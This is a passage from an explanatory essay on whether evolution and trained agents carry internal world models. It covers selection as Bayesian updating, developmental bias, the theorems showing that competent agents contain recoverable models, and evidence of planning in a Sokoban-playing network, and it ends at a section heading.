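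Mutation can be blind in this sense even if some changes are far more common than others, as long as none becomes more common because it would help. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) treats point mutations, which change a single position in the DNA, as random only with respect to their effects on fitness, and even that only to a first approximation. Iacovacci compares each mutation to a small randomised trial in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring is the treated subject. The difference in their fitness measures what the mutation did, but only after the mutation has occurred. The trial is fair only because mutation is blind, just as a drug trial is fair only if the doctors don't pick who gets the drug.

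Two arguments nevertheless credit evolution with a model. One starts from the mathematics of selection and the other from the way organisms develop.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose three types of plant make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a population, and each plant leaves 1, 2 or 3 offspring, depending on its type. The replicator equation, a basic model of selection, multiplies each type's frequency x by its fitness w and divides by the mean fitness w̄:

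xᵢ′ = xᵢ · wᵢ / w̄

The mean fitness is 1.7, so the new frequencies are about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

Suppose a doctor gives three diagnoses the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and knows that the diseases cause a rash in 10%, 20% and 30% of patients respectively. If the patient has a rash, the probabilities become 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. In natural selection, the frequencies of types in the population correspond to the prior probabilities, fitness to the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 1, 2 and 3 give the same result as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

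Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently pointed out this correspondence between natural selection and Bayesian updating. A device that Francis Galton built for a lecture in 1877 had already illustrated it. Campbell describes the device in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (2016). Beads in a top compartment represent the traits of the parents. They fall past a partition cut to the shape of the fitness distribution, which diverts some of them out of sight, and the rest represent the traits of the next generation. Galton used the device to explain natural selection, and statisticians now use it to explain Bayes' theorem.

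Campbell concludes that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference, because he defines any process that involves a Bayesian update as one. By that definition, Galton's box of beads also performs Bayesian inference. Shalizi put the point the other way round, writing that Bayesian updating "also follows the replicator equation". Many other processes follow it too. For example, when three debts grow at different rates, their shares of the total change in exactly this way, although no learning takes place.

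### What the population would be a model of

Each of the doctor's diagnoses gives a probability to the rash. A plant that leaves two offspring doesn't obviously give a probability to anything. To treat it as a hypothesis, one has to read its fitness as a prediction about the environment. Bettencourt and colleagues do this in *Redefining Fitness* (2025), where the fitness of type s in environment e is

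w(s, e) = α(e) · p(e | s)

The factor α depends only on the environment, and p(e | s) is the probability of that environment when type s is treated as a hypothesis.

Fitness can sometimes be read as the probability that a hypothesis gives to an environment. Suppose plant A leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while plant B leaves 1 in a wet year and 2 in a dry year. Dividing these numbers by α, with α = 5 for wet years and 2.5 for dry years, matches A to a hypothesis that gives wet years a probability of 60%, and B to one that gives them 20%. In the long run, A takes over if more than about 39% of years are wet, and a Bayesian would come to favour the 60% hypothesis under the same condition. Someone who found a meadow full of A could therefore infer something about the climate, so the population contains a recoverable model of it.

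The Bayesian reading fails if we add plant C, which resists a fungus and leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 2 in a dry one. C does as well as A in wet years and better in dry ones. No two hypotheses can differ in this way, because each one's probabilities must add up to 1, so the one that gives dry years a higher probability must give wet years a lower one. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) proves, for two-player games, that the Bayesian reading is impossible whenever one type does at least as well as another in every circumstance and better in at least one. In these games, the opponent's actions take the place of the kinds of year. If there are more types than circumstances, the reading fails for almost all fitness values, even when no type has this advantage over another.

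One can keep this reading by adding a third kind of year that never comes and supposing that A assigns it more probability than C does, but then A's "prediction" is only another name for its lower fitness. A plant that resists disease has improved without predicting the weather any better, and many adaptations are probably like this.

Fitness can also depend on the makeup of the population. A rare colour pattern, for example, may protect a moth only while it stays rare. Likelihoods in Bayesian inference don't change in this way, since the probability that a patient with a given disease has a rash is the same however many doctors believe in that diagnosis. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation.

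The correspondence extends to populations with several levels, such as genes within cells and cells within bodies. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, note that a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, just as the likelihood of a general hypothesis in a hierarchical Bayesian model is the average likelihood of the specific hypotheses under it. The merging of independent units into a new kind of individual, as when single cells formed the first multicellular organisms, corresponds to adding a level to the model and checking whether the average fit improves. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the depth of life's hierarchy reflects how much data about the environment evolution has integrated. This claim goes beyond the algebra, which works for any fitness values, including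 those of a plant that merely resists a fungus.

### What mutation does to the correspondence

The replicator equation covers only selection. Suppose one offspring in ten mutates, with an equal chance of becoming either of the other two types. Mutation then changes the frequencies from 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353 to 0.300, 0.350 and 0.350. Bayes' rule has no such step. A doctor using it doesn't move probability from one diagnosis to another without new evidence.

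Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that selection followed by mutation matches how a hidden Markov model's predictions are updated. These models are a standard tool for tracking something that changes and can't be observed directly. Similarly, a radar tracker predicts where a ship will be from how ships move, corrects the prediction with the next noisy reading, and repeats. In evolution, fitness corresponds to the correction and mutation to the prediction.

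Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, proved a version of this for continuous traits in continuous time. Their fitness function rewards traits that match a noisy signal of a hidden quantity. If traits mutate in the same way as the hidden quantity moves, the distribution of traits follows that quantity as a statistical filter would.

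That proviso matters to whether evolution has a model. A radar tracker needs a description of how ships move, and this description is the only part of the mathematics that could be a model of the environment. In the correspondence, the pattern of mutation takes its place. But biologists describe mutation as blind. Mutation rates depend on how cells copy and repair DNA, and there is no general reason why they should match the way a climate drifts or a parasite changes.

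### A use for the correspondence

Steven Frank, who worked on the Price equation (see the previous section), also noticed the similarity to Bayes' rule. Campbell reports that Frank dismissed it as an analogy that had "never developed into a coherent framework" for understanding selection. But Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) have since used it in *Fitness and Overfitness* to ask how complex organisms should become.

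In machine learning, a model with too many adjustable parameters tends to overfit, which means that it fits chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new data. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated organisms that use a table of numbers to turn three environmental cues into three traits. Organisms with more non-zero entries in their tables, up to nine, counted as more complex. The environment's own table gave the best response to any set of cues, and random noise affected fitness in each generation. The simulation had 2,000 organisms at each level of complexity.

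In any single generation, the fittest organism was usually one of the most complex. Yet after 1,000 generations, the dominant organisms typically had about as many non-zero entries as the environment's table. Some member of the most complex group always happened to suit the current cues and noise, but it was a different member each time, and one generation's winner tended to do badly in the next. Rappeport and Nitzan call this "overfitness", and it occurs even without a penalty for complexity. When they replaced the environment's table often enough, even simpler organisms won, because the best members of the complex groups never had time to become predominant within them.

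The Bayesian view thus led to a result about selection that is hard to see otherwise, but it didn't give the search a model for choosing new candidates. The response rule inside each organism came to fit the environment, and every rule was present from the start because the simulation had no mutation.

### Development as a memory of past selection

The second argument concerns where new variants come from. Selection acts on bodies, and a mutation changes the body through development, so a random change in DNA need not produce a random change in form. For example, if one gene affects the growth of both of a hare's forelegs, a mutation in it will lengthen or shorten both, and a hare with one long foreleg will hardly ever appear. Stansfield and Parsons (2024), in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, describe development as biased, meaning that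 it produces variation more readily in some directions than in others.

Development itself evolved, so past selection could have shaped the bias. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can acquire knowledge from past experience in this way, as learning systems do. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that, on the conventional view, evolution can't produce adaptations to an environment that the evolving population hasn't yet encountered.

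Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the idea in a simulation. Each organism has a starting pattern of gene activity, G, and a matrix B that sets how strongly each gene switches every other gene on or off. Applying B repeatedly turns G into an adult pattern of pluses and minuses. The adult has four modules, pictured as parts of an insect, such as antennae and forewings. Each module has four elements and two useful states. For the forewings, + + − − means wings and − − + + means no wings, while the other 14 combinations are useless mixtures. (The article counts 2¹² possible adults, which implies twelve elements, but four modules of four make sixteen.) Kouvaris and colleagues used eight combinations of useful module states as the class of targets and left out their exact opposites.

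Evolution works by hill climbing. In each generation G mutates, and sometimes B does too, by much smaller amounts. The mutant replaces the original only if it is fitter, which in the basic version means that its adult pattern is closer to the current target. Only three of the eight targets are ever used for this "training", and they take turns, with a switch every K generations. Afterwards, Kouvaris and colleagues froze B, drew 5,000 random starting patterns and counted the adults that developed from them. Before evolution, every adult pattern was equally likely. After it, the results depended on the conditions:

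| Conditions during evolution | Adults that development then favoured |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three training targets |
| New target every 40,000 generations | The three training targets and, less often, three unseen members of the class |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000 generations, with noise in the targets | The training targets, with unseen members somewhat more often than without noise |
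| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours weak connections | Much the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours few connections | All eight members of the class |

The compromise combined the most common state of each module. It did best on average when the targets changed too fast for development to adapt to any one of them. When they changed very slowly, development became so rigid under the first target that it couldn't adapt to the others. No switching rate alone produced the whole class.

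The training targets explain why a penalty on connections helped. Elements within a module always vary together, so every target supports the connections between them. Any correlation between modules is accidental, but three targets are too few to avoid one. Two modules can't agree in exactly half of three targets, so the correlation between them is at least one third in magnitude. Without the penalty, B gradually incorporates these accidental correlations, and adults that break them become rare. A penalty that removes weak connections and keeps strong ones leaves each module intact and free to combine with the others.

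Kouvaris and colleagues saw the same curves engineers see when a network overfits. At first, development came closer to both the training targets and the class as a whole. Later, it kept improving on the training targets but got worse on the class. Noise only delayed this decline. A penalty on strong connections stopped it, and the penalty that favoured few connections reduced the error on the class to zero. When that penalty was too high, however, B stored nothing and every pattern was as likely as at the start.

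The learned bias also sped up later evolution. With B frozen and only G free to evolve, organisms that had evolved under noise or a connection cost reached new targets faster than those that had evolved without either. The networks with few connections were the fastest. In all the other groups, development couldn't produce one member of the class within the 2,500 generations allowed.

The experiment shows only that hill climbing can do this in an environment built to suit it. A preference for few connections is an assumption of the kind discussed with the no-free-lunch theorem, and it helped here because the targets consisted of independent modules.

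### How much development can store

Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, gave the gene network the harder task of leading from each of several embryonic states to a different adult state and then holding that state. They evolved a population of 100 organisms with 100 genes each in three environments that alternated at random. Selection produced networks that could follow all three paths.

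The capacity measurements used networks built from a formula, not evolved ones. The number of paths a network could reproduce accurately grew in proportion to its number of genes, by about two to six paths for every hundred genes. The increase was larger when fewer genes were active at once. This storage was quite robust. Small errors in the embryo had little effect, although deleting connections did more damage, especially in the evolved networks.

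An organism with such a network can return to an old form much faster than it could evolve that form from nothing. Szilágyi and colleagues mention an extinct colour pattern of the butterfly *Heliconius cydno*, which a biologist recreated by breeding wild-caught butterflies, and mutant chickens that grow teeth like a crocodile's. They also suggest that stored forms may help explain how hundreds of species of cichlid fish arose in Lake Victoria within 15,000 years, but their model shows only that this is possible.

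Field data give some evidence that bias matters in real organisms. Biologists measure the direction in which a population has the most heritable variation, which Dolph Schluter called the "genetic line of least resistance". Stansfield and Parsons report that sticklebacks have evolved close to this line for at least 4 million years, and that in one study evolution was three to four times slower when selection favoured a different direction. There are counter-examples. Where evolution does follow the line, the bias may have steered evolution, or selection may have shaped the bias to fit the directions it already favoured. Stansfield and Parsons think both happen, but only the second would mean that development had learned from selection.

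Mutation itself might also carry traces of the past. "Evolution and Learning: Used Together, Fused Together" (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) is a letter replying to Watson and Szathmáry, and its subtitle echoes the rule of thumb that brain cells which fire together wire together. In a separate article, Livnat argues that genes used together tend to fuse, because mutation results from mechanisms in the genome rather than mere accident. If this is right, past use affects which mutations occur as well as what they do to the body. That would weaken the claim that mutation is random, but Livnat stresses that it doesn't require organisms to pass on what they acquire in life. It also wouldn't evaluate any variant before it has lived.

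### One structure that belongs to both levels

The matrix B makes it harder to separate the search from its product. B is part of the organism, since it builds the adult that selection tests, but it also affects which variants come next. Before B has evolved, a mutation in the forewing genes usually gives a useless mixture of wing and no wing, and several elements have to change before the module reaches its other useful state. Afterwards, a mutation tends either to do nothing or to switch the whole module.

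As part of the search, B is a model of where good candidates lie, much like the covariance matrix in CMA-ES. CMA-ES keeps its matrix outside the candidates, in a part of the program that its designers wrote for the purpose, whereas a lineage can keep such a record only in its organisms. Like the matrix in CMA-ES, B doesn't predict any candidate's fitness. It records only which traits went together in successful bodies, not what in the environment, such as wind or predators, made those bodies successful.

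Most models inside organisms don't have this double role. A rat's map of its surroundings guides the rat but doesn't affect how the rat's offspring vary. A structure belongs to the search if changing it changes the distribution of new variants, as changing B does.

Watson and colleagues describe two ways besides development in which the products of evolution alter the search. Organisms change their surroundings, including the other species they live with, and so change the selection that acts on them. Organisms also sometimes merge into larger units that reproduce as one, which changes what selection acts on. Watson and colleagues find it unclear whether either kind of change tends to make later adaptation easier or harder.

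### Why this is not foresight

In the simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues, development produced insects that no environment had yet favoured. This required no foresight. The matrix of gene interactions, B, evolved only because it helped to build adults that fitted the current target, and its effect on later variation was a by-product. Kouvaris and colleagues also represented the whole population by a single genotype, so lineages that were good at evolving couldn't outcompete those that weren't.

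Suppose two populations have met the same three targets. One will next meet another target from the same class, and the other will need something new, such as a half-formed wing. The process can't make their matrices differ in preparation, because every change to B depended on a target that was already there. A chess program, by contrast, can reject a move because of a position that has never occurred on the board.

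The bias therefore helps only as long as the future resembles the past in the relevant way. The first population will reach its new target quickly. The second may be worse off than it would have been without the bias, because its development has almost stopped producing forms between wing and no wing, such as a half-formed wing.

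## Why a search without a model can yield a product that has one

If no animal can do a task well without information about how its environment works, the animals that have this information will do better. A search that keeps whatever scores well will then keep the information too, without having to represent it.

How much information a product needs depends on its tasks. Suppose the robots in the factory example carry ore between 20 sites. A robot that always goes from the same mine to the same depot can follow a fixed routine. But if each robot gets a new destination every morning and starts from wherever it stopped the night before, there are 380 possible trips. A robot could store a separate routine for each trip, or it could store which paths connect the sites and work out every trip from that. Copying the best robots favours either design, as long as it gets the robots to their destinations.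 Someone could also use the 380 routines to draw a map of the useful paths, so even a robot without a map carries much of the information in one.

Several theorems make this argument precise. Their premises concern what the product can do, not how it was made, so they apply equally to animals, trained networks and hand-written programs. They show what a competent product must contain, but not that a particular search will find one.

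### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives the usual statement as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. A good one makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy.

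The proof establishes less than this slogan. Jonathan Richens and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby, under several strong assumptions, showed only that a good regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. The "model" is this assignment of actions to states.

But the action can be the same for every state. Suppose a sailor has to keep a cabin dry, and closing the hatch keeps it dry in any weather. The best policy is then always to close the hatch. By the theorem's standard this policy is a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. John Wentworth had discussed the same problem in 2021.

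Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. For example, a cruise control that holds exactly the right speed on any constant slope must contain a component that can generate a constant signal. But Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that earlier results of this kind apply to specialised, exactly optimal control, rely on strong axioms, or do not show what an agent must represent.

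### Coping with a changed environment

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that stays close to the best possible result across a large enough family of changes to parts of its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Suppose a gardener waters the plants whenever a barometer reads high, then learns that the barometer has jammed. A gardener who knows that the weather moves the barometer will ignore the reading and look at the sky, but one who knows only that high readings and thirsty plants go together has no way to adjust. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* extends this intuition to argue that, to control an outcome despite many disturbances, an agent has to take account of the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions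 in which the agent's own actions affect the causes.

### A model from either-or choices

Richens, Everitt and two colleagues then turned from new environments to new goals. Their 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

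A simple goal is to reach certain states, or to take a certain action in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can consist of a sequence of simple goals, or of several alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth, n, is the length of its longest sequence.

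The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about the agent.

To recover a transition probability, Richens and colleagues give the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a robot falls over with probability P when it runs across wet clay, and an observer wants to find P. The observer gives the robot this goal: either beep, then run across the clay ten times and fall at most k times, or flash a light, then run across ten times and fall more than k times. Its first move commits the robot to one of the alternatives. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

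| k | At most k falls | More than k falls | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Flash |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |

An optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3. The switch point is the median number of falls in ten runs, which is always within one of 10P, so the observer can estimate P as 3/10. The observer needs to see only the robot's first move for each k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

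A less competent robot may miss the right switching point, but not by much. With δ = 0.4, it may beep at k = 2, where its chance is 38% and the bound requires 37.2% (60% of 62%). It can't beep at k = 1, where its chance would be 15% and the bound requires 51%.

In general, if P̂ is the estimate of P, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each run counts as two subgoals and the first move as one more, so ten runs give a depth n of 21, and 25 runs give 51. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the bound at n = 51 is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.75 has a bound twice as large, and its goals would need a depth of 201 to bring it back to 0.1. For an optimal agent the bound is loose, because the median over 25 runs is within 1 of 25P, so the estimate is within 0.04 of P. For rare events, even a small error can be large relative to P. If P is 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.02,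 so the agent could be treating the event as impossible.

The proof uses only about as many goals per transition as there are runs, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every conceivable goal of depth n. But an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions (combinations of state, action and outcome), so 25 runs for each would still require about 50,000 goals.

Unlike older theorems that derive beliefs from choices, the theorem recovers the environment's true dynamics. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they held particular beliefs and maximised expected utility. Those beliefs can be false, and one might attribute some set of beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Instead of assuming consistent preferences, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, which depends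 on the world.

The recovered model is weaker than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. Suppose the ground can be wet, slippery, both or neither. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal. But it generally doesn't show whether the wetness causes the slipperiness or the reverse, which a robot would need to know to predict what happens if someone spreads gravel. Nayebi adds that the model can't answer counterfactual questions. It may show how often robots fall when they run and when they walk, but not whether a robot that fell while running would have stayed upright if it had walked.

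### The experiment with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agent chooses between getting an outcome n times in a row and missing it k times in a row. If the outcome has a probability of 0.8, the chance is 11% for getting it ten times in a row, 20% for missing it once and 4% for missing it twice in a row. A good agent therefore chooses the miss when k = 1 and the ten in a row when k = 2. Using the midpoint, k = 1.5, and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5 gives an estimate of 0.79 for the probability.

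They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise for any δ below 1, but the method still worked as long as they did well on average.

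These agents were model-based, however. The experiment shows that the extraction procedure can recover a model from their choices alone, but not that training by trial and error produces one.

### Agents that need only the next step

The error bound is undefined at n = 1 because it divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for myopic agents, which must achieve each goal at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can derive a limit on any transition probability from its policy.

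Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to turn on a light. It only needs to press the one that is more likely to work. If both work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether the buttons work 1% or 99% of the time. The robot's choices may therefore reveal how actions rank for each goal, but not how likely any action is to work. Nayebi traces the weakness of the good regulator theorem to this case, because a constant policy, such as the sailor's, can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

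Richens and colleagues suggest that their main theorem bears on how intelligence evolved. The either-or goals in the proof are simple navigation tasks for a single agent. If an animal had to succeed at such tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, it would need a world model. This would be true even without any special social or environmental pressure, such as the complex social life or uncertain food supplies that some prominent theories use to explain planning and imagination.

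The theorem implies that an animal has a model only if the animal faces enough different goals. A rat may have to cross the same field to find water, reach food or escape a cat, and different facts about the field matter for each goal. An adult barnacle stays on one rock and filters food from the water, so the theorem does not imply that it has a model of the shore.

### Reading the dynamics off an agent's values

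Many model-free algorithms, including Q-learning, derive a policy from estimates of future reward, called values. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when these values determine the environment's dynamics.

With a single goal, they often don't. Suppose five states form a line, the agent can move one state left or right, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Arriving in a state is then worth 0.9^d, where d is the number of steps still to go:

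| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal at state 3** | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| **Goal at state 1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

In state 2 the agent can also jump, and it values the jump at 0.81 when the goal is at state 3. If the jump always leads to the same state, that state must be 1 or 5, but both would give this value. Different models of the environment can therefore give the same values, which researchers call value equivalence. A second goal at state 1 distinguishes the two destinations, because for that goal the jump is worth 1 if it leads to state 1 and 0.66 if it leads to state 5.

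The goal at state 1 would have been enough on its own, because all five states are at different distances from it. It would not be enough if the jump could have random results. A jump that always leads to state 3 is worth 0.81 for this goal, and so is a jump that leads to state 1 about 45% of the time and to state 5 otherwise.

Letcher and colleagues proved that the same holds more generally. For almost any reward functions, one goal is enough to determine the dynamics of a deterministic environment with finitely many states, and as many goals as states are enough in a random environment. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible results. However, more than one goal is generally needed. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments in which no single goal determines the dynamics, even given the values of every policy at every discount factor.

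Their method for extracting the model, P-learning, works like Q-learning in reverse: it adjusts a model of the environment until the model is consistent with the agent's values. In its simplest form, the update for one state and action is

P ← P − α · Mᵀ(MP − Q)

P lists the estimated probabilities of the possible next states, and Q lists the agent's values for the action, one for each goal. M is a table like the one above, with a row for each goal and a column for each state. MP gives the values implied by the estimated probabilities, so MP − Q is the error. The update adjusts each probability according to that state's contribution to the error. The step size α has to be small enough for the updates to converge.

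If the only goal is at state 3, the columns for states 1 and 5 are identical. Every update then changes both probabilities by the same amount, so any final difference between them comes from the first guess. With enough suitable goals, the first guess doesn't affect the result. If the agent's values are also exact, the method converges to the true probabilities.

An agent's values can contain more information than its policy. Suppose a myopic agent gives no weight to anything after the next step and has a separate goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there. Its value for an action is then the probability that the action leads to the goal. Together, these values form a complete transition model, even though the agent's policy doesn't narrow down any of the probabilities.

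### How few goals were enough

Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a model-free, value-based algorithm, a case the 2025 experiment didn't test. One environment was FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells in four connected rooms. To check each model they extracted from the agents, they used it to plan routes to unseen goals, then tried those routes in the real grid.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result on unseen goals |
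|---|---|---|
| Every move works as intended | 1 | Optimal |
| Half of all moves go off to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The set-up partly explains two of these figures. In the version with one goal, the reward also included a random penalty for every cell, which breaks ties like the one between states 1 and 5. In the version with four goals, the extraction procedure was given the information that each move leads to one of the four neighbouring cells or leaves the agent in place. With only five possible outcomes, four suitable goals are enough in theory. The third version did better than the theory guarantees, since the worst case requires 68 goals.

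In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent learned to bring its fingertip to four positions. Its value estimates were fairly inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These were close to optimal at reaching a more distant position, specific joint angles and specific joint speeds, although none of the original agent's goals had involved speed.

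Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method, which starts by assuming that the next state is close to the current one. But the agent clearly matters too. Letcher and colleagues compared 42 network sizes, with ten training runs for each, and found that agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate extracted models. The rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98. This correlation is across network sizes in one environment, so it doesn't show that the better models caused the better performance.

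Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock to climb a hill. One agent had four goals for position and the other had four goals for speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. They conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the models also share most of their errors, which may come from the shared extraction method.

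The method has been useful only with agents that learn such values and observe the full state of their environment. Nobody has yet tested it on very large finite environments.

### Agents with uneven skills

The 2025 theorem assumes a single bound, δ, on the agent's failure rate for all the goals it covers. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic in *World Models in Pieces*. They proved that if a deterministic agent chooses its actions from only the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, then for any δ between 0 and 1 it will break the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can add up to such a failure. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best possible agent at each of 300 stages succeeds only about 5% as often as that agent.

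This weakens one consequence of the theorem without contradicting the theorem itself, which applies at any fixed depth. Richens and colleagues point out that even a high failure rate allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. But Lu and colleagues' result means that for many imperfect agents the failure rate will not stay the same as the depth increases.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. Success at a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and an agent can be completely wrong about everything else. If the agent passes the test for a transition, the error is at most

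1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of attempts in the test. For 25 attempts and P = 0.5, this gives 0.02 if δ is 0 and 0.055 if δ is 0.1. For transitions that fail the test, a model built from the agent's behaviour can be badly wrong. In the published algorithm, however, the tester has to supply the true probability and check that the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore certify that an agent has learned a known fact, but not discover an unknown one.

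Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average, which gives a theoretical basis for the experimental results of Richens and colleagues. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one side has a 75% chance and the other 25%, always choosing the wrong side loses two thirds of the achievable success, so an agent that loses only 2% on such bets can choose wrongly at most 3% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent with the same 2% loss can choose wrongly half the time. So only bets with clearly unequal chances reveal much about what the agent has learned. Nayebi shows that low average losses on the whole set of test goals are enough to recover a model with a small average error.

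### Hidden states and the difference between having and using a model

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent can't see the full state of its environment. Nayebi explains that different underlying dynamics can then produce exactly the same observable results. For example, if wet clay and dry clay look the same to the robot, its chance of falling is a mixture of two probabilities. Nayebi proved that good average performance on suitable prediction tasks still requires memory, because the agent has to tell apart histories that lead to clearly different predictions. The agent has no such reason to tell apart situations that its tasks never test.

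Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reached a stronger conclusion under a different assumption. If δ is below one half, the theorem still holds for agents with limited observations and for agents that choose partly at random. The limit is needed because an agent that decides every either-or goal by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that goals with just two alternative sequences, like those in the 2025 experiment, are enough.

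The result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

Cifuentes also noticed that the goals in the proof require very little planning. After its first move, the agent can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the clay often enough and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only has to judge correctly which of two outcomes is more likely. A time limit or a penalty for delay might make the theorem false in this setting.

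These theorems therefore show only that a model can be recovered from the agent, and Richens and colleagues say they don't prove that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model also may not be the one that guides the agent, if any model does. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, the procedure may fail to find the model, although examining the agent's internal activity might reveal it. To recover the agent's own model, one has to assume that the agent has one and does nearly as well as possible according to that model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes.

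## Models and plans found inside networks trained without a model

The recovery theorems do not show whether an agent uses its model. Researchers can check this in a trained network by reading its activations, changing them, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that learned to play a puzzle game from reward alone.

### A Sokoban player

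In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes. They used an actor-critic algorithm, which contains no description of what a push does and makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than the network predicted.

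The best network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and the same small computation updates every square from its neighbours. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels that were not in its training set. A network whose structure copies a standard planning algorithm solved 56%, and one built to simulate the future solved 84%.

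Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should handle new layouts, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last point, they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. On levels with seven boxes, the network lost only 3.5% of its performance.

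Such behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce it. For example, if information takes several rounds of computation to spread across the board, waiting would help even a network that never considers future moves.

### Reading and editing the plan

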